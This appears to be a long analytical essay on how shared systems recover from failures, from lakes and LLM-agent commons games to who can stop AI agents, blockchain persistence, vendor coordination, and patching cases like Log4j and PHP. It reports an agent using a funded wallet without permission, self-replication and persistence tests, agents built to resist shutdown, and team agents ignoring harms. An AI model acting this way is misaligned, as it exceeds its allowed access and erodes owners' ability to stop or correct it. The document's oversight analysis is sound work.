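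Lake Veluwe, a shallow lake in the Netherlands, had clear water until phosphorus from sewage works and farmland fed blooms of algae in the late 1960s. In 1979 managers cut the phosphorus entering the lake by about two thirds. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues report in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* that phosphorus and algae fell promptly, but the water stayed murky. Wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring up the mud, and the plants that would have held it down were gone.

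The whole lake cleared only in 1996, 17 years after the cut. By then severe winters had ended the algae's dominance, plants had returned to the shallows, and commercial fishing had reduced bream from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. The lake had lost its plants when phosphorus rose above 0.20 milligrams per litre and regained them only when it fell below 0.10, a clear case of hysteresis. Ibelings and colleagues caution that field data alone cannot prove which of these changes cleared the water.

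Leftover pollution can also delay recovery. *Lake responses to reduced nutrient loading*, by Jeppesen, Søndergaard and colleagues, compared 35 lakes in Europe and North America. In most of them, phosphorus took 10–15 years to settle at a new level after nutrient inputs were reduced, because the mud kept releasing stored phosphorus. Lakes where fresh water replaced the old more quickly did not settle much sooner.

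### Commons shared by AI agents

Experiments with language-model agents provide little evidence about recovery because they have mostly tested whether agents exhaust a resource, and a collapse usually ends the run. Several build on GovSim, a simulation in which agents fish a lake for 12 rounds. Most groups in the original study failed to preserve the resource, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version in which the lake holds up to 100 units, whatever the agents leave doubles each round, and the stock collapses below 5. If everyone stopped fishing, a stock of 5 units would refill the lake in five rounds, whereas cod stocks grow far more slowly.

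In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of four agents with equal power kept a shared pool near capacity, while groups with unequal power exhausted it earlier and more often. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a lake whose capacity shrinks from 100 to 56 units, which lowers the sustainable catch from 50 to 28 units a round. The five agents together need 35 units a round, so meeting their needs is sustainable at first but depletes the lake after it shrinks.

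One agent's restraint can decide whether a loss is permanent. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a game in which a full stock falls to zero and never recovers if every agent over-harvests in the same round. If one agent in 100 holds back, the stock regrows to about 1.5% of capacity. It would then pass half of capacity within ten rounds if every agent held back.

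Some shared resources are refilled from outside, so their recovery does not depend on how much is left. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave 4 to 16 researchers an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. One agent running on Claude Opus 5 and acting for everyone reached 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents reached 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. Adding a lead agent that directed the others improved the results. Such waste loses a lot of value, but a budget that somebody refills each night is full again the next evening.

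Agents may not use a resource even after it has recovered. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents chose between two simulated servers. One had failed and recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down. With basic instructions, or with a reminder of the rules, agents made 1,152 choices and never picked the recovered server. When they also received both a 69-word explanation that the server could recover and a report that dated each server's status separately, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose it 58% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it 99% of the time.

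The agents then crowded the recovered server. In another test, nine Haiku agents learned that one request to the recovered server had succeeded, and all nine chose it. That server could process six jobs, while the other sat idle with room for two. Operators who reopen a service should therefore announce that it is working and spread out the returning demand.

### Which agent resources have to regrow

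Unlike a fish stock, a digital resource can be restored from a copy. If the operators of a tool registry kept a good copy of its files, they may need only hours to restore it. Using the files does not consume them either. But whatever people and agents must keep supplying has to regrow, so the resource takes as long to recover as its slowest part that nobody can copy.

Public data falls between the two cases. Restoring an old copy of a question-and-answer site brings back the old answers, but not the people who would have written new ones. If agents have filled the site with unreliable text, that text stays in other people's copies after the agents stop posting, much as phosphorus stays in a lake's mud.

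Volunteer reviewers are the closest match to a fish stock, and they can have a minimum viable level. Suppose 100 volunteers check the entries in a registry, each can check 10 a week, and 800 new entries arrive each week. Keeping up takes at least 80 volunteers. If 30 leave, the other 70 can check only 700 entries a week, so the backlog grows and more people may give up. Operators can lower the minimum by reducing the number of entries. If 500 of the 800 come from automated accounts and the operators block them, 30 volunteers are enough, and the remaining 70 can clear the backlog.

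The hospital network's operators could reload last week's reputation scores, but if those scores are unreliable or lost, only new trades can replace them. Suppose the service scores a supplier after 50 completed orders, and a supplier normally fills 10 orders a day. A new score then takes 5 days, which is within the hospitals' seven days of stock. If agents refuse nine in ten orders because the supplier has no score, it takes 50 days, and if they refuse every order, the supplier never gets a score.

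## Can anyone switch the agents off?

The cod and the lakes in the previous section could recover only after somebody reduced the harm. In an agent ecosystem, reducing the harm requires someone with the power to stop the agents. Open environments have no central authority that could stop every agent, but a single agent is usually easier to stop because it depends on things that other people supply.

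### Listing the parties that can stop an agent

An AI agent needs a model, a machine to run on, accounts, money and a network connection. Whoever supplies one of these can stop the agent by withdrawing it, and the owner can stop it directly.

| Party | How it can stop an agent | Why it may be unable to |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Ends the program or withdraws its permissions | The owner has died, lost the keys or gone out of business |
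| Model provider | Stops answering the agent's requests | The agent runs on a model that anyone can download |
| Host | Switches off the machine | The host does not know which machine runs the agent |
| Credential issuer | Cancels accounts and access keys | The services that the agent uses do not require an account |
| Payment service | Freezes the agent's money | The agent holds a currency that nobody can freeze |
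| Network operator | Blocks the agent's traffic | Blocking it would also cut off people who need the connection |

An auditor can draw up this list for a real agent by recording who supplied everything the agent used in the past month. A party stays on the list only if it can identify the agent, has the legal and technical power to cut it off, and can do so before the repair deadline. For example, a court order that takes a year would come too late for a hospital with seven days of stock. The surest check is a drill in which the auditor asks each party to stop a test copy of the agent and times the response.

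*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) reports that some services accept cryptocurrency for the use of openly available models and do not require customers to open an account. Such a seller could cut off all its customers by closing down, but it would struggle to single out one agent among them.

If no party passes these tests, nobody can stop the agent in time. The deployments to examine first are those whose owner does not reply, those that pay their own bills and those that run partly on programs without an administrator. For a whole ecosystem, the auditor also needs to know the smallest group of parties that can together stop every agent. If 1,000 agents have 1,000 owners but all use one company's hosted model, that group is a single company, which is also a single point of failure.

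### Why a program on a public blockchain keeps running

A blockchain is a record that many independent computers keep jointly. On Ethereum, one of the largest, these computers are called validators. The record can also hold programs, called smart contracts, and every validator stores a copy of each one. Anyone can run a program by sending a request and a fee. One validator adds the request to the next block of the record, and the others rerun the program and accept the block only if they get the same result.

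Switching off one validator therefore does not stop the program, because thousands of others hold the same code. Nobody can quietly edit the code either, since the other validators would reject the results of an altered copy. Some authors keep an administrator key, a secret code that lets its holder pause or change the program. An author who never had such a key, or has given it up, cannot stop the program any more than a stranger can.

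Validators can refuse to handle a program's requests, but this mostly just delays them. If a share q of validators refuse and the network picks a validator at random for each block, a request waits 1/(1 − q) blocks on average. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if 80% refuse, the average wait is 1/0.2 = 5 blocks, or one minute. If 99% refuse, the average wait is 20 minutes. To stop the program completely, a majority would have to agree to reject every block that contains such a request.

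Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade. Other blockchains have had repeated outages, so running on a blockchain does not guarantee that a program stays up.

### What such a program still depends on

Most people reach a blockchain program through an ordinary website, or front end, which its host can take down. The program keeps running, but few people know how to use it directly. Many programs also need outside data. A lending program, for example, needs the current price of the assets that borrowers have pledged, and whoever runs the price feed can cut it off. Some programs have an upgrade key, whose holder can replace the code. Allen and colleagues observe that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralized in name only.

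Cutting off agents' money could also stop them. Many agents would use stablecoins, tokens whose value follows the dollar. Two issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze their tokens and do so when authorities impose sanctions. An agent also stops when its wallet is empty, because it can't pay the fees. But *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) points out that anyone can revive it by sending it money, even decades later, so a judge should not count running out of funds as a permanent stop.

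Simpler programs can run entirely on a blockchain, but AI agents need a host for their language model. Running the model on the blockchain would cost far too much because every validator would have to repeat its calculations, so it runs on ordinary machines elsewhere. Some hosts use sealed hardware, which prevents even the machine's operator from reading or altering the program inside, but the operator can still switch the machine off.

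*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an experimental agent on a test version of the Solana blockchain. The agent is a neural network with 416 adjustable numbers, far simpler than a language model. On 2 August 2026 its developers permanently gave up the power to change its programs, so nobody can edit its code. Whoever controls the workstation that runs it can still halt it, because each step needs a mathematical proof that takes the workstation about 39 seconds to compute. One version also needs signed data from a single designated feed, so whoever controls the feed can halt that version too.

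### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 a thief used a flaw in its code to take about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth more than $50 million. The contract had no administrator who could reverse the transfer, but the fund's rules delayed the thief's withdrawal for several weeks, which gave the community time to argue about a remedy.

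In July most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers installed new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Hu and Fangting write that halting one contract took a contested split of the entire network. A minority objected that a blockchain loses its purpose if its users can rewrite it, and they continued the old record as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

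So the theft was reversible in practice because enough people agreed to reverse it before the thief could spend the money. Many of them had a direct interest in the outcome, since The DAO had raised a large share of all the ether in existence. A smaller victim would probably not get the same treatment. Rewriting Ethereum would also not recover money that an agent had already exchanged for goods or other currencies, because it can't reverse deliveries or payments made outside Ethereum.

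### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't easily trace who paid whom. It runs on Ethereum, and in 2020 its developers gave up the power to change its core contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. Its website went offline, Circle froze the stablecoins at the sanctioned addresses, and for a time well over half of Ethereum's new blocks came from systems that left out its transactions. The contracts kept working, though users had to wait a little longer for their transactions to go through, as the formula above suggests.

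In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that smart contracts nobody can change are not "property" that the Treasury may sanction, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

The authorities had more success against people. In 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run a money transmitting business that moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, as the U.S. Attorney's Office in Manhattan announced in *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*. The jury did not reach a verdict on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. A judge has set a retrial for 26 April 2027, while Storm's request for an acquittal is pending (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer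 Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026).

Allen and colleagues explain that the prosecution depends on whether Storm ran a service or only wrote code. They ask who the operator would be if an AI agent set up and ran a service by itself. The contracts would keep running whether or not Storm was convicted.

The sanctions made the program harder to reach and deterred law-abiding users, but did not end it. This kind of quarantine is enough if the harm depends on how many people use a program, but not if a few determined users can do the damage.

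### Botnets

A botnet is a group of computers that criminals control through malicious software. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass orders to one another, so police have no central server to seize. In 2014 the FBI and partners in other countries still disrupted GameOver Zeus, which had infected an estimated 500,000 to one million computers. They redirected the infected machines to servers under their own control, which cut off the criminals and helped identify the victims.

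Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers and cameras, kept running after the arrest of its suspected authors in 2021. It collapsed in August 2023, after somebody with the authors' signing key sent out an update that disabled it. Conficker, a worm, began to spread in 2008. An alliance of companies blocked the internet addresses from which it fetched instructions, but it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade later.

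Every computer infected by the GameOver Zeus or Mozi botnet had an owner who could have cleaned it, but that is of little use when most owners don't know their machines are infected. Stopping these botnets quickly took a single party that could reach all the machines at once.

### AI agents that hold their own money

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that pays for its own operation and acts without continuing human involvement. The paper sorts agents into four levels by what can still stop them. At the first level, a sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by closing its accounts. A second-level agent earns enough to cover its own costs but runs in one place, so the host can stop it. A third-level agent has copies in several places, and a shutdown works only if people remove copies faster than new ones start. A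 fourth-level agent also adapts to countermeasures. Qu and colleagues argue that such agents could appear soon but accept that none exists yet.

Deployed agents fall well short of the fourth level. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes TEE_HEE, an agent on sealed hardware with sole control of a cryptocurrency wallet and its account on the social network X. Nobody else can log in as the agent, but X can still suspend the account.

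The best-documented case is Spore.fun, which the company Phala launched in December 2024. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token and paid for its computing from the proceeds. An agent could create offspring if its token reached a total value of $500,000, and had to delete itself if the token didn't reach that value in time. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, counted 13 descendants over four generations. By May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

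Spore.fun's agents depended on Phala's network of sealed machines to run their language model and on X, which limits automated accounts, to attract buyers for their tokens. The developers also kept a switch that could end any agent. Hu and Rong call these dependencies "stacked veto points". The experiment shows that agents can cover their own costs for some months in a speculative market, but it is not evidence that they can resist a shutdown.

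Most agents in business are becoming easier to stop. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the card issuer recognise purchases made by an agent, according to Reid and colleagues, so either can refuse them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends wallets with spending caps, human approval for large payments and a way to revoke the agent's authority in an emergency. With these controls, the owner and the payment service can still stop the agent.

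### What tests of 2025 and 2026 found

An agent that outlasts its owner has to keep running and pay its bills. Researchers have tested parts of both abilities. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported that some of thirty models from eight families could copy themselves when connected to tools for operating a computer. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) built a test that grades copying and persistence separately, which is sensible because a copy that stops an hour later achieves little.

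An agent can make a working copy of itself much more easily on a researcher's own machine than on somebody else's. Allen and colleagues summarise an evaluation in which models managed many of the steps needed to set themselves up on outside infrastructure but could not complete the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. This suggests that credential issuers matter more than their place in the table implies, since their checks can stop an agent before it starts running.

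Those results come from older models. Allen and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the length more than triples in a year, so failures in early 2025 are weak evidence of what current models cannot do.

The evidence on income has changed even faster. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues pointed to the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent had done so on 2.5% of projects. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The index does not measure whether an agent can find clients or make a profit, and Qu and colleagues knew of no good test that weighs an agent's earnings against its costs.

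Qu and colleagues mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week from 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running that model for a week would cost about $168, leaving roughly $32 for everything else. Savings could matter more than income. The $114,072 in the Spore.fun wallet would pay for about 13 years at a dollar an hour if it kept its value, so waiting for an ownerless agent to run out of money is not a reliable way to stop it.

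Withholding money may also fail if an agent can find some elsewhere. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to test it. When it could not get free ones, it used a funded wallet without the owner's permission, as Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*. The tokens came from a test network and had little real value, and the model was trying to finish its task, not to survive.

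### Resistance to censorship and resistance to correction

People have good reasons to build systems that nobody can switch off. A government can't order an ownerless payment system to cut off a dissident, and no company can close it by going bankrupt. The Amazon outage of October 2025 interrupted many services because they shared one provider. A program run by thousands of independent validators would not have failed in that way.

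The same property also prevents mistakes from being corrected. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* describes a flaw that lets an outsider prevent a new agent from registering. A small change would fix it, but the developers gave up their keys, so they can only publish a new version and leave the flawed one in place. Anyone who steals an agent's secret key also gains permanent control of the agent, because the design has no way to replace a stolen key.

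Hu and Fangting explored a compromise, a fictional standard dated 2035 that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When they looked for ways to attack it, they found that forged death records could hand a living person's agents to a thief, and that every safeguard against forgery added another institution that users would have to trust. Their exercise is speculative, but any system that can be stopped has a similar problem, because someone could steal or abuse the power to stop it.

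Whether an abusive shutdown or an uncorrectable error is the greater danger depends on what the system does. Users of a payment network in a repressive country may fear a shutdown more. Patients have more to fear from an error in a service that supplies their medicines, because they can't wait for a replacement. An ownerless component is acceptable in such a service only if the people who depend on it can bypass it within the repair deadline.

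### The list for the hospital network

In the example network, each of the 240 owners can stop its own agent. The five vendors can probably stop all of them, if they host the agents or manage their accounts. If both model families run on their developers' servers, those two companies can also stop all the agents. If one family is a model that anyone can download, its developer can't stop the agents that use it, but the hosts of those agents can.

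Switching off the reputation check would be more useful than stopping every agent, which would not restart deliveries. The operator of the reputation service can suspend the scores for everyone, and each owner can tell its own agent to ignore them.

The situation would be worse if the reputation service were a blockchain program without an administrator key, because nobody could delete the false complaints. This is a realistic possibility, since Allen and colleagues describe a standard, ERC-8004, for keeping agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum. The failure would still be reversible, because a bad score does harm only if agents act on it, but one operator could no longer fix it alone.

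An agent can also keep running after its owner is gone. Suppose a supplier goes bankrupt and its selling agent, which pays for its own hosting, continues to accept orders that nobody will fill. The registry can still remove the agent from its listings, and the hospitals' banks can block payments to it. The agent would then keep running without doing the network any further harm. Hospitals that had already ordered from it would still have used up days of their seven-day stock while they waited.

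## Will the separate owners act together?

A failure may continue even if every agent in the network has someone who can stop it, because each of those people may wait for the others. Suppose the operator of the hospital network's reputation service does not respond. The five vendors would then have to update their agents to ignore the scores, which each could do within hours.

### What holds the owners back

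Each vendor sees only its own customers' orders. Refusing an order looks like a sensible response to a bad score, and only somebody who compared all five vendors' records would notice that nearly every order was failing. The hospitals' shelves would be empty before any vendor noticed the pattern.

The first vendor to act also puts itself at a disadvantage. If its agents ignore the scores, it exposes its customers to dishonest sellers and may have to pay for any fraud, while its rivals keep checking the scores and advertise that they do.

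The vendors could share the risk by agreeing to act together, but contracts often forbid vendors from showing one customer's trades to another firm. Competition law also makes companies nervous about agreeing with rivals to stop or restrict a service. An agreement to end an emergency might well be lawful, but the lawyers need time to confirm that, and the hospitals have only seven days.

Some owners will not be found in time, since platforms such as Moltbook have far more agents than identifiable owners, and some agents may have no owner.

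### A game for two vendors

Suppose two vendors, A and B, supply all the agents in a network, and a failure ends only if both pause their agents for a day. The table shows each vendor's gain or loss, in thousands of dollars, compared with letting the failure continue.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 4, B gains 1 |
| A continues | A gains 1, B loses 4 | Both get 0 |

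If A expects B to pause, A does better by pausing too, with a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If A expects B to continue, A does better by continuing. Both vendors pausing and both continuing are therefore stable outcomes, so the vendors can stay stuck in the failure even though both would prefer to end it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

Let p be the chance, in A's view, that B will pause. Pausing pays for A if

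2p − 4(1 − p) > p

which means that p must be above 0.8. A vendor that is 75% sure of its rival will keep its agents running. If an emergency fund repaid 3 of the 4 that a lone pauser loses, the threshold would fall to 0.5, and the fund would pay nothing if both vendors paused.

Promises help in this game because a vendor that believes the other's promise has no reason to break its own. They stop helping if a vendor that stays open alone gains 3 instead of 1. Staying open is then the better choice whatever the other vendor does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The vendors would need a contract or a regulator to impose a fine of more than 1 for staying open.

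### Everyone, or only most

The number of owners that a repair needs can matter more than how willing they are. Suppose a larger network has 20 vendors, and each acts within a week with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 act is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

while the chance that at least 15 act is

Σ C(20, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 15 to 20, ≈ 0.99

The same vendors fail 88% of the time if the repair requires all of them to act, and about 1% of the time if it requires three quarters of them. Removing a leaked file requires action by every company that received it, while restarting trade usually requires only most companies to act.

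The lower threshold gives each vendor less reason to act. When 15 of the 20 vendors are enough, one vendor's choice decides the outcome only if exactly 14 of the other 19 act, which happens about 3% of the time. When all 20 must act, it decides the outcome about 14% of the time. A vendor that realizes this may leave the job to the others, and if every vendor's probability of acting drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the chance of reaching 15 falls to about 42%.

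The calculation also assumes that the vendors fail to act for unrelated reasons. If instead the only obstacle is one they all share, such as the same legal advice, and it stops all of them 10% of the time, the chance of success is 90% whether the repair needs 15 vendors or 20. Requiring fewer vendors helps when a few fail to act, but not when a shared obstacle stops them all.

### Log4j

Software repair offers the best evidence on how long the slowest owners take to act. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. In December 2021 its maintainers published a fix for a flaw that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a particular line of text.

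The security company Tenable found the flaw on about 10% of the machines it examined that month and on 2.5% in October 2022, when 72% of organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine. Of the vulnerable machines, 29% had been free of the flaw and then acquired it again, for instance when somebody installed a program that contained an old copy. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. In 2025 about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to the software company Sonatype, although the fixed versions cost nothing.

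Part of the delay comes from programmers building software out of other people's components. Google's researchers counted more than 35,000 Java packages affected by the Log4j flaw. Most of them used Log4j only indirectly, through other packages, often five levels down. If each maintainer in such a chain takes a week to update, the last program gets the fix about five weeks after the first. Tools that agents build from other agents' tools would have the same problem.

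### The PHP fixes of October 2026

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, fixed two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in (PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026). One of them dated back to an audit in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix because each option risked breaking other software. Work stalled and restarted for months. Because consensus gives each member a veto, the team could not choose a fix until everyone agreed.

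Nobody in 2024 knew how to turn the flaw into an attack. The security firm Calif later found a way, and on 11 August 2026 one of its researchers reported both flaws. The fix became the foundation's top priority. Close to 100 vendors worked towards an embargo, an agreement to keep the fix secret until a set time so they could all have it ready.

An embargo holds only if everyone keeps it. If each of 100 vendors independently keeps a secret with probability 0.99, all of them keep it only 37% of the time. The PHP embargo began to leak on 19 October. A forum user who did not know of the restrictions accidentally revealed the news, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

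At 07:41 that morning Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software, published the fix on its own. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other vendors had confirmed attacks and that he had told the group. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that people had only been probing for weaknesses and that nobody had told the PHP team. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sides with the foundation, arguing that somebody is always probing. Amazon later reported an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the release, though it could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. Lorenc was therefore right that attackers had a head start, but the early release also let any attacker study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Each side could believe it was protecting users, which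 makes an embargo hard to enforce.

The largest hosts received the fix before the public did, and Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits this with preventing many break-ins. The hosting company DreamHost soon reported that it had updated its entire network, so its customers did not have to install the fix themselves. Whittaker also thinks luck played a part, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Some attacks still succeeded, and Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes researchers who found on 25 October that attackers had taken over 25 servers.

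Many other servers may never get the fix. PHP's maintainers no longer repair versions older than 8.2. The day before the release, about 79% of the PHP services that revealed their version were running an unsupported one, according to Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 & CVE-2026-109619)* (2026). Owners who hide the version may look after their servers better, so the true share could be lower. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

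### Y2K

Older programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they could read the year as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. The US federal government had 61% of its most important systems ready in November 1998, 92% at the end of March 1999 and 99.9% by the middle of December. Only scattered faults occurred when the date arrived.

In October 1998, Congress also made cooperation easier by protecting companies that shared information in good faith about their readiness for the year 2000 computer problem and temporarily exempting such sharing from competition law. A 2015 law gave similar protection to companies that share data about cyberattacks, but it lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time.

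Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea prepared much less and also had few serious failures. Some of the spending was probably unnecessary, although these countries benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

Y2K was an easier problem than the one the hospital vendors face. Everyone knew the deadline years ahead, and an owner that did nothing would mainly have broken its own systems, so repairing them paid off whatever the other owners did. An agent failure would arrive without warning, and the vendor that acts first may lose by it.

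### Teams with a shared goal

Owners with identical interests would still have to decide who should do the repair. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this problem in teams of AI agents that all ran on the same model and worked for one client. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brings the average to $1,445.

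A single agent did the task, and so did a team in which a manager agent split the work among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. More capable models do not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on another task.

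Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed harm outside their own part, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Having agents review one another's code did not close the gap, and a group chat helped only somewhat, with two of the models. A safety lead with authority to change any file worked better. The most reliable remedy was a safety lead together with a written safety specification that the manager shared with everyone.

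The experiment is only indirect evidence about companies, which have lawyers, reputations and competing interests. But conflicting interests are unlikely to make responsibility clearer, so a network of separate owners probably needs an incident lead at least as much. The owners would have to give the lead authority before a failure, because nobody could impose a lead on 240 organisations during one.

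### What exists for agents

Some schemes for sharing information already exist. In 2024 MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, launched one through which companies exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. Neither gives rival vendors an emergency line to each other, which they would need to meet a seven-day deadline.

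Signatures can reduce the number of parties that have to act. A publisher signs a tool with a secret key, and agents accept the tool only if the signature is valid and not on a list of withdrawn signatures. Whoever keeps the list can disable a bad tool everywhere at once if agents check the list before each use and refuse to run the tool when they can't reach the list. Without such checks, installed copies can keep running after the tool is withdrawn. In September 2025 the security firm Koi discovered that postmark-mcp, a tool that lets agents send email, was secretly copying messages to an outside address. The tool disappeared from its public registry, but installed copies kept leaking email until their owners removed them.

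The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, held a workshop on such gaps in Paris in 2026. The foundation's *New Memo*, published in September, summarises the resulting proposals. Standard agent IDs and registries would help investigators find owners, and incident reports would let somebody see the whole ecosystem. Liability rules, insurance and procurement standards could change the incentives for a vendor that hesitates to act. The memo's five areas for action also include testing how agents interact, and monitoring that can contain a failure automatically. The summary does not include an exemption from competition law like the one Congress granted for Y2K.

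Reid and colleagues map who can act on each risk and identify some that fall to no existing body, including gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. They offer the map to help governments decide where to intervene, but make no policy recommendations. The map leaves out dealings between two consumers' agents, where there may be no company responsible for either side.

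In the hospital network, waiting for all 240 owners to act would almost certainly fail. If each acted within the week with an independent probability of 0.9, all 240 would do so about once in 100 billion attempts. Trade between a hospital and a supplier, however, needs only those two to ignore the scores. If half the hospitals and half the suppliers did so, a quarter of the 8,000 pairs could trade again, and each of those hospitals would have about 100 suppliers to choose from. But if only one supplier sells a medicine, the hospitals that need it depend on that supplier's decision.

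## Do the repair tools still work during the failure?

Owners who agree to act still need tools that work. To correct the scores in the hospital network, engineers at the reputation service must log in, read its records and tell 240 organisations what has changed. If any of these steps runs through the service that failed, the repair can't start. This is a circular dependence, where people can repair a service only with tools that need that service.

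Microsoft's cloud, Azure, provides a small example of a failure disabling a repair tool. Customers manage their Azure services through one gateway, which checks each request against access policies. The Stack reports that an automatic process replaced some keys by mistake, which left the gateway unable to fetch those policies. Even an administrator with every permission could not have used the gateway to repair it.

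### How to find the loops

An auditor can find most loops by listing, for each service and repair tool, what it needs to run, who must log in to repair it, and how they log in. The example below covers four services at a small company. Name lookup turns machine names into network addresses.

| Service | What it needs to run | How staff get in to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Name lookup | Through login |
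| Name lookup | Nothing else on the list | Through login |
| Chat | Login and name lookup | Through login |
| Status page | Nothing else on the list, because another company hosts it | With a separate password |

Suppose all four services fail at once. To find which ones staff could restore, the auditor crosses off every service that they could restore with nothing else working, then every service that needs only the ones already crossed off, and repeats until nothing changes. Any service left is in a dependency loop or depends on one. Here the auditor can cross off only the status page, so the company could tell its customers about the failure but couldn't end it. Staff can't repair name lookup without logging in, and login doesn't run without name lookup.

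An emergency account on the name lookup machines, with its password in a safe, lets staff restore name lookup. If login is also broken, staff would have to log in to repair it, so they need a second emergency account on the login machines. They can then restore chat. Services restart in the order they were crossed off: name lookup, login, chat.

If a service has two ways in, only one has to work, but the auditor must trace the second as carefully as the first. A password in a safe is useless if the only person with the key can't enter the building, or if the account also requires a code sent through chat and chat is down.

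Some circular dependencies block repairs only after a delay. If the failure takes down the login system, an engineer who logged in beforehand may stay logged in for eight hours and could repair everything in that time. But if that engineer goes home after six hours, nobody on the next shift can log in. An hour-long drill would miss this problem, so the drill should last longer than the longest login session.

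### Google, Facebook and Rogers

On 2 June 2019 a faulty maintenance program at Google shut down the software that controls its network in several locations. Traffic congested the remaining links, which slowed or interrupted YouTube, Gmail and many cloud customers for up to 4 hours and 25 minutes. According to Google's incident report, engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools had to compete for the same congested network. Some engineers travelled to secure sites that Google keeps for such emergencies, and others lowered the priority of less important traffic to make room. They found the cause after about an hour and a quarter. The shutdown had also wiped configuration data, which they had to rebuild before the network could recover.

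On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, Facebook staff issued a command to measure the capacity of the company's backbone, the private network between its data centres. A bug in the program that should have blocked the command let it through, and it disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, stop announcing their own location when they lose contact with the data centres, so they all stopped at once. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours, although the name servers were still running.

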